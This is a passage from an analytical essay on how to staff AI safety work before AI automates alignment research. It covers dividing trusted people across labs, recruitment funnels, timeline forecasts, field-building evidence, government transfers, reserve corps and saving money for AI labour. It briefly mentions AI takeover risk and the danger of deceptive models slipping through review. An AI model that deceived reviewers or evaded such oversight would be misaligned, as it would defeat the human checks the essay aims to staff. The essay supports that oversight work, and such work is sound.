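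A compromise does better than either. When one lab has a 50% chance and the other five have 10% each, the best division puts about 27 people in the favourite and six or seven in each of the others. (In general, n + 10 should be proportional to the square root of a lab's chance of leading, as long as that doesn't make any n negative.)

| How 60 people are divided | All six labs equally likely to lead | One lab has a 50% chance | Equal chances, but a lab needs at least 20 people |
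|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in one lab | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 20 in each of three labs | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 27 in one, six or seven in each of the rest | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 10 in each of six labs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The favourite is always among the labs with the most people. In the last column, a lab gets the full benefit if it has at least 20 people and no benefit otherwise.

The formula also quantifies Shlegeris's view of Anthropic. If all 119 of its safety staff were trusted people, a generous assumption, one more would raise its benefit by 0.0006. A fourth person at a lab with three would raise that lab's benefit by 0.055, about 90 times as much. Even if Anthropic were ten times as likely to lead, the fourth person would add about nine times as much expected benefit. I wouldn't rely on the figure of 90, because the formula was chosen for convenience, but almost any formula with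 diminishing returns would favour the lab with three.

However, that calculation assumes that managers would listen to the fourth person as much as to someone at Anthropic. A lab may have only three safety people because its managers don't want more, and a person they ignore adds nothing, however few safety people the lab has. She might also learn much less there than at Anthropic, where colleagues could teach her to judge a difficult result.

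### Whether one careful lab is enough

The spread estimate counts only the leading lab. *Ten people on the inside* considers two scenarios, one with a single irresponsible leader and one in which several companies, some of them careless, deploy powerful AI at about the same time.

If a single company leads, people outside it can still help. Shlegeris expects many more worried people outside the company than inside it, and suggests that responsible companies that have fallen behind should do safety research the leader can use. If that works, Anthropic's large staff would be useful even when another lab is ahead, and concentrating people there would be less of a drawback than the table suggests. The leader would still need enough staff who could recognise a useful technique and get someone to implement it.

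If several companies have dangerous systems at once, one careless company could cause a catastrophe. Suppose n / (n + 10) is now the chance that a lab with n trusted people avoids disaster, and that all six labs have to avoid it. With ten trusted people in each lab, the chance that all six succeed would be less than 2%. Raising it to 50% would take 82 people in each lab, or 492 in total. This estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes that a lab without any trusted people is certain to cause a disaster, but the increase from 60 people to almost 500 comes entirely from changing how many labs have to avoid disaster. I would like to know more about that number than about any other assumption in the three estimates, and recruiters can't change it.

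Shlegeris advises people at a careless company to concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe and to leave research meant for general use to people at other companies. That would reduce the number of jobs to fill, but the company would still need someone to do the narrower job.

### Threshold or steady gain

The estimates also differ in how much it matters to fall slightly short. Each additional reviewer seems to add a little safety, so a lab that needs 25 and has 24 checks two fewer results a day and is nearly as safe. The role estimate is closer to a threshold. If nobody competent is approving models for internal use, filling the other five functions may not help much, because a bad model can still get through.

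Influence can have a threshold too, though not necessarily a number of people. Ten more researchers on the Superalignment team would probably not have made up for the loss of Sutskever. The number of signatures did matter for the staff letter that brought Altman back to OpenAI, because the board could have ignored 70 much more easily than 700.

Shlegeris and his critics disagree partly about how the benefit grows as more safety-minded people are added. Shlegeris expects that ten thoughtful people can achieve a lot, which would mean the benefit rises steeply from the start. Rohin Shah thinks selection matters more. If he is right, a lab could go from three safety staff to ten without noticeable improvement, then improve a great deal after hiring an eleventh who knows how to get the head of research to make a decision.

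The last column of the table shows how this affects placement. With a threshold of 20, ten people in each of six labs achieve nothing, whereas 20 in each of three give an even chance that the leading lab has enough. Someone who places people one at a time and doesn't know the threshold could reasonably send the next few to the same neglected lab until they can cover the main functions between them, and then start on another. Sending one person to each lab would look fairer, but each might be the only person at their lab who wanted to wait during the critical window.

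## Whether recruiting now fills the roles

Premise 5 of the staffing argument is that recruiting now improves the odds of having trusted people in important posts when the critical window opens. For this to work, a new recruit would have to start working on AI safety, get a job at a lab or in government, earn enough trust to hold an influential post, and still hold it then.

### From recruit to post

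Suppose a programme recruits 100 able people. Half of them enter the field, and 30% of those join a frontier lab or a relevant part of government. If 40% of this group reach an influential post before the period of automated alignment research begins, and 80% of those are still there when it does, the programme has supplied about five people. If only 10% reach such a post in time, it has supplied about one.

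| | Window opens in about five years | Window opens in about a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 100 | 100 |
| Enter the field | 50 | 50 |
| Join a lab or government body | 15 | 15 |
| Reach a post with influence in time | 6 | 1.5 |
| Still hold it | 4.8 | 1.2 |

At these rates, filling the 108 lab posts in the earlier role-by-role estimate would take 2,250 recruits for the later window and 9,000 for the earlier window. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because many people would need more than a year to enter the field and get hired.

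The percentages are invented, but two programs provide some evidence about the first step. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them, or about 14%, now have full-time safety roles. The rate is much higher for MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In one analysis of its alumni, 49% were working on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Using 14% for the first step gives 1.3 people in post for the later window, while using 78% gives 7.5. Some of the difference is due to selection, since MATS fellows were already more likely to enter the field.

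The number of posts is also limited. A recruit who becomes head of alignment takes a job that another candidate would have had, and if that candidate was just as good, the recruitment has achieved little. This may be less of a problem for senior jobs, since 80,000 Hours finds that the best applicant for a safety job is often significantly better than the second best.

How long the third step takes depends largely on where someone starts. Marius Hobbhahn got a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He trained in machine learning, began safety research on the side in 2022, and did MATS in early 2023. He then founded Apollo Research, about eight years after reading the book but not much more than a year after starting safety research. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 but didn't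 make a grant until 2022. She took over its technical safety grants in late 2023, after everyone who had worked on them had left. A first-year student who hears about AI safety today is unlikely to hold an influential post by 2028, but an experienced research manager or civil servant might.

### When the window might open

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly brought its forecasts forward this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

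Three months later, after METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic, the change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

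Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They used several methods to work out the implications and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But METR considered its estimate of AI's contribution very uncertain, and Lifland and colleagues warn that their quickly published modelling may contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

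Other forecasts are decades later. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, in which 1,580 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier labs, who publish less than they used to.

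These forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they are about different events. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. AI could do most alignment research long before it meets that definition. The critical window should open even before a superhuman AI researcher exists, since AI only has to do much of the research, and human researchers may still be needed. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's AI R&D is weak evidence that the window may be close.

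The wording of the question matters too. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their date for doing every task, and the survey report can't fully explain the gap. The forecasters who predict later dates also have a worse recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. Experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to doubt that the window will open as late as 2050, but 18 months of progress can't establish that it will open in 2027.

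### Which window to recruit for

Recruiting supplies more people if the window opens later. If the window is equally likely to open in one year or in five, 100 recruits produce an average of three people in post, and the later date accounts for 2.4 of them. The two dates would contribute equally if the earlier one had an 80% chance.

However, one person might matter more in an early window. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much an effort would achieve if AI R&D were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case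 would therefore have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can immediately start direct work meet this condition. It is harder for new recruits to meet. In the funnel, the same 100 recruits yield only a quarter as many people for the early window as for the later one, so each person would have to do five or six times as much good in the early window.

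That could happen if the field keeps growing. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, from which many AI safety researchers have come, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate it would be between 2.4 and 7.5 times its present size in nine years. If a lab has ten trusted people in the early window and would have 40 in the later one, the earlier formula for spreading people across labs implies that one more would add about six times as much in the early window. Recruiting would then be about equally worthwhile for either. (The growth that makes later recruits less valuable would itself come partly from recruiting, of course.)

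Whom to recruit depends on when automation comes. Forethought considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable if full automation comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. If the window won't open until the 2040s, it is too early to recruit people into particular posts. Even if only 5% of them left each year, fewer than half would remain in 2042, and a programme could recruit their replacements in the 2030s.

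thezvi argues that a good plan has to work if the crucial events come in 2027, and also if they don't. By that standard, a recruitment drive aimed only at students is a bad plan, but so is ending student recruitment because of one forecast.

### The case for field-building

Asya Bergal, who works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, made a detailed case in 2026 for this work, which she calls capacity-building. Her basic argument is that someone might nearly double their impact by spending a little time getting an equally talented friend into AI safety for the rest of the friend's career. This works only if such friends are fairly easy to persuade, and Bergal thinks the evidence shows they are.

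Her team surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including lab employees, staff at safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list the four most important influences on their career path, without suggesting any, and 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. The most common answer was university groups (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

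Bergal acknowledges that her team found survey respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations it was evaluating. She adds that respondents may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because Coefficient Giving was asking the questions. The answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, before public interest in AI surged, and Bergal warns against treating them as current evidence. She also collected stories from people whose work she considers important, including Hobbhahn, and admits she cherry-picked the stories.

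Even a perfect version of this survey would provide little evidence about senior posts, because its questions were about why people chose their careers, not why they were promoted. A researcher may owe her interest in alignment to a university group but her influence at the lab to a manager. The survey also left out people who attended the same events and then went into finance. It is therefore fairly good evidence that field-building helps with the first step of the funnel, but almost no evidence about the third. Coefficient Giving could learn more by finding out where its 2020 respondents work now and which decisions they can affect.

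Bergal thinks many of the people whom METR, Apollo, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring could found or help lead a field-building organisation, and would do more good there. Her AI governance colleagues at Coefficient Giving largely agree. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wasn't sure how many of those hires could do this, but thought anyone who could should strongly consider it.

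BlueDot is a rough test of this advice. 80,000 Hours cautiously assumes that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field. That would still equal almost 100 whole careers from a team of seven, or about 14 per staff member. At the funnel's later rates, each staff member would have put 1.4 people in influential posts in time for the later window, but only 0.3 in time for the earlier one. Someone who could hold such a post herself would therefore do slightly better to recruit others if she expects the window in five years, but much worse if she expects it next year. BlueDot has been running since 2021, so a recruiter who starts now and has only a year would probably place fewer than 0.3 people.

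The mix of people in training doesn't fit the staffing argument very well either. Kairos and Constellation expect only about 300 people to do AI safety fellowships outside research in 2026, compared with about 2,000 research fellows. If AI takes over carrying out research, the field may be training too many people to do that work and too few for government or management, which is close to Africa's advice on funding. Some of the projects Bergal wants to fund would help, such as programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area and workshops for policymakers.

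### Where the trainees go

The main worry about training programmes is that people come to learn about safety and then take jobs building more powerful models. In the analysis that found 78% of MATS alumni doing alignment work, only 1.4% were working on capabilities. A later comment from the MATS team, based on tracking alumni's careers over time, gave a less favourable ratio of eight safety jobs to every capabilities job. The two figures may count jobs differently, but if the ratio worsens as alumni become more senior, that would matter because the staffing argument is about senior posts.

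A defender of MATS responded that even a much worse ratio could be good for the world. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio between them falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The MATS team went further in its comment and guessed that one new safety researcher might offset 100 new capabilities researchers.

These calculations assume that everyone in a safety job makes AI safer. Someone objected that a method which makes today's models behave well may speed up capabilities without working on models smarter than people. A graduate who develops such a method would count towards the eight in MATS's ratio even if she did more harm than good. A junior researcher at Anthropic also counts the same in the ratio as the only person at a careless lab who can get a launch delayed.

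A more serious objection came from a commenter on Bergal's post, who argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, products of field-building around existential risk. If the labs count, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far, because it helped start the race that it now recruits people to manage. The commenter wasn't sure that they should count.

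Oliver Habryka finds it plausible, but not obvious, that field-building's overall effect has been strongly negative. He argued that anyone who blames field-building for the labs must also credit it with everything else that followed, including a group with a long public record of worrying about these problems for altruistic reasons, which people now turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He complains that some field-building undermines what other field-building has achieved, so some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad.

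Bergal largely agreed with his reply. She doesn't think the labs' founders sped up AI by much, and she thinks that without the safety movement, people would be facing the same risks with less awareness of them. She also expects new programmes to accelerate AI much less than earlier ones may have, because so many other people and so much money have since entered the field.

Her point about the future is stronger than her point about the past, since one more fellowship would hardly add to the AI industry's current excitement about AI. But the founding of the labs raises another problem for premise 5. The founders, if they count as recruits, are the most successful the field has had. They got through every step of the funnel and reached the top posts, where they have more institutional power than any head of alignment will have. Safety-minded people can evidently reach powerful posts, but that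 has not been enough to get them out of the race.

### Moving people who are already trained

An experienced safety researcher can skip the first step of the funnel. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that many safety researchers at the labs should leave for governments or nonprofits, though he doesn't want everyone to leave at once. He argues that the labs have reached diminishing returns because they already have a lot of safety researchers, and when one leaves, the others will pick up some of her work. He thinks researchers overestimate how much their particular agenda depends on them and underestimate how useful their general knowledge would be to a government.

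Irving also found that a government body could do things a lab or nonprofit couldn't. Other governments were more willing to listen when the institute presented its own research together with work by METR or Apollo than when those groups approached them directly. His advice conflicts less than it seems to with Shlegeris's view that every lab needs at least a few concerned employees, because both imply moving people away from places that already have many, most obviously Anthropic. Irving has since left government to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that is hiring.

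A transfer doesn't increase the number of trusted people, and whoever moves has to earn influence again in a new organisation. Transfers can also be slow. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), even the US government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months more, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take over a year. A researcher who applied on the day a one-year window opened might get her clearance after it had closed. Many of the best candidates aren't US citizens and can't get a clearance at all. Others own shares in AI companies and would have to deal with conflict-of-interest rules. People who intend to move should therefore do so before the window opens, even though their present work will still seem important then.

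### Persuading people already in post

Persuading someone who already has influence may be quicker than recruiting. In the funnel, 100 recruits produce about five people in post for the later window, so persuading five incumbents would achieve as much if they are competent and act on their new beliefs. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed to, including the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China.

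Persuading even one of them may be hard. Irving recalls arguing with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained to behave well would keep doing so as it became much more capable. Amodei thought that good behaviour would generalise, while Irving expected a sudden change once models surpassed people. Irving says they still disagree seven years later, even though both have had access to excellent evidence and each other's arguments.

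Other people have changed their minds quickly. In response to METR's report, AI Futures moved its forecasts by more than a year within days. But forecasters are supposed to change their minds, and they risk little by doing so. A chief executive who accepted the same evidence would still face pressure from investors and competitors. Persuasion is also better at making people concerned than at making them competent. An afternoon's workshop might convince a minister that deceptive AI is a real danger, but it won't teach her to tell whether an experiment has ruled it out.

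She might at least learn whom to ask. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends raising awareness in advance so that people can get up to speed faster when they have to make decisions. Cotra makes a similar point about ideas that depend on wide agreement, such as a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down and use AI labour for protective work. She thinks people take years to get used to such ideas, so advocates can usefully start before anyone is ready to agree.

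### Reserves

Governments could also prepare people who keep their current jobs and serve only when needed. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. The government would vet and clear them in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods with job protection like military reservists have. This would cost much less than permanently employing hundreds of specialists at close to lab salaries, and the reservists would keep up with the latest models through their regular work.

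Cotra's first grants show how quickly a prepared person can take on a new job. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding, and Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. She already knew the research, the organisation and many of the people in it. An outsider who knew as much about AI would probably have needed much of that time to get permission to spend money.

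The institute designed its corps for crises such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted cyberattack, when the government knows that something has gone wrong. The critical window may start without such an event. A lab might be about to rely on a doubtful result without anyone outside noticing, and then nobody would call up the reserves. Labs may also refuse to release their best people when the labs need them most. Reservists would also have knowledge but little authority, unless a law gave them the power to inspect a model or delay its use. Even so, a corps could be useful within a year if the government cleared its members now, while a student recruited today would probably still be studying then.

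### Saving money for AI labour

Foundations could also recruit fewer people and save money to buy AI labour during the window. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on people's salaries. She thought that in a few years it might mostly go on access to AI models or the chips to run them. Wiblin described an extreme version in which a foundation holds billions of dollars until the window opens and then spends them very fast.

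The labs might not sell access to their best models. Cotra expects them to sell early in the window, because she thinks the leading companies will be within about a month of each other and will need the revenue. If one of them pulled ahead, it might keep its best model for its own research. The price could also rise sharply, since a lab can't use the computing power it sells to train a stronger model. A foundation could protect itself against high prices by investing in chipmakers, or by buying chips and renting them out until it needed them, but it would still need a lab's permission to run the latest model.

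Forethought expects money to be more useful if the window comes later. If AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, too few projects will be able to make good use of tens of billions of dollars, and the scarce resource will be people who can start at once. On longer timelines, a foundation could increase its spending gradually, and it might have more time to pay for AI systems that do research about as well as people. It could add as many of these as it could afford without having to find or train each one, as it would with human staff.

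Money mostly buys the kind of labour that premise 1 expects to become abundant. A funder could pay for thousands of AI agents to check a lab's published research, for example, but that wouldn't give the funder a vote on whether the lab uses a model. The funder would also need people to decide what the agents should work on, unless AI could do that too.

The foundation itself would find it difficult to spend so much in a hurry. At Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually found a grant and convinced a manager, who then had to convince someone more senior, sometimes through as many as four layers. Cotra didn't think anyone would trust that process with a billion dollars, and she didn't know what should replace it. Wiblin imagined the donors hesitating for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. The foundation would need to have already hired someone who could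 tell them whether the window had opened and which AI-run projects were worth the money.
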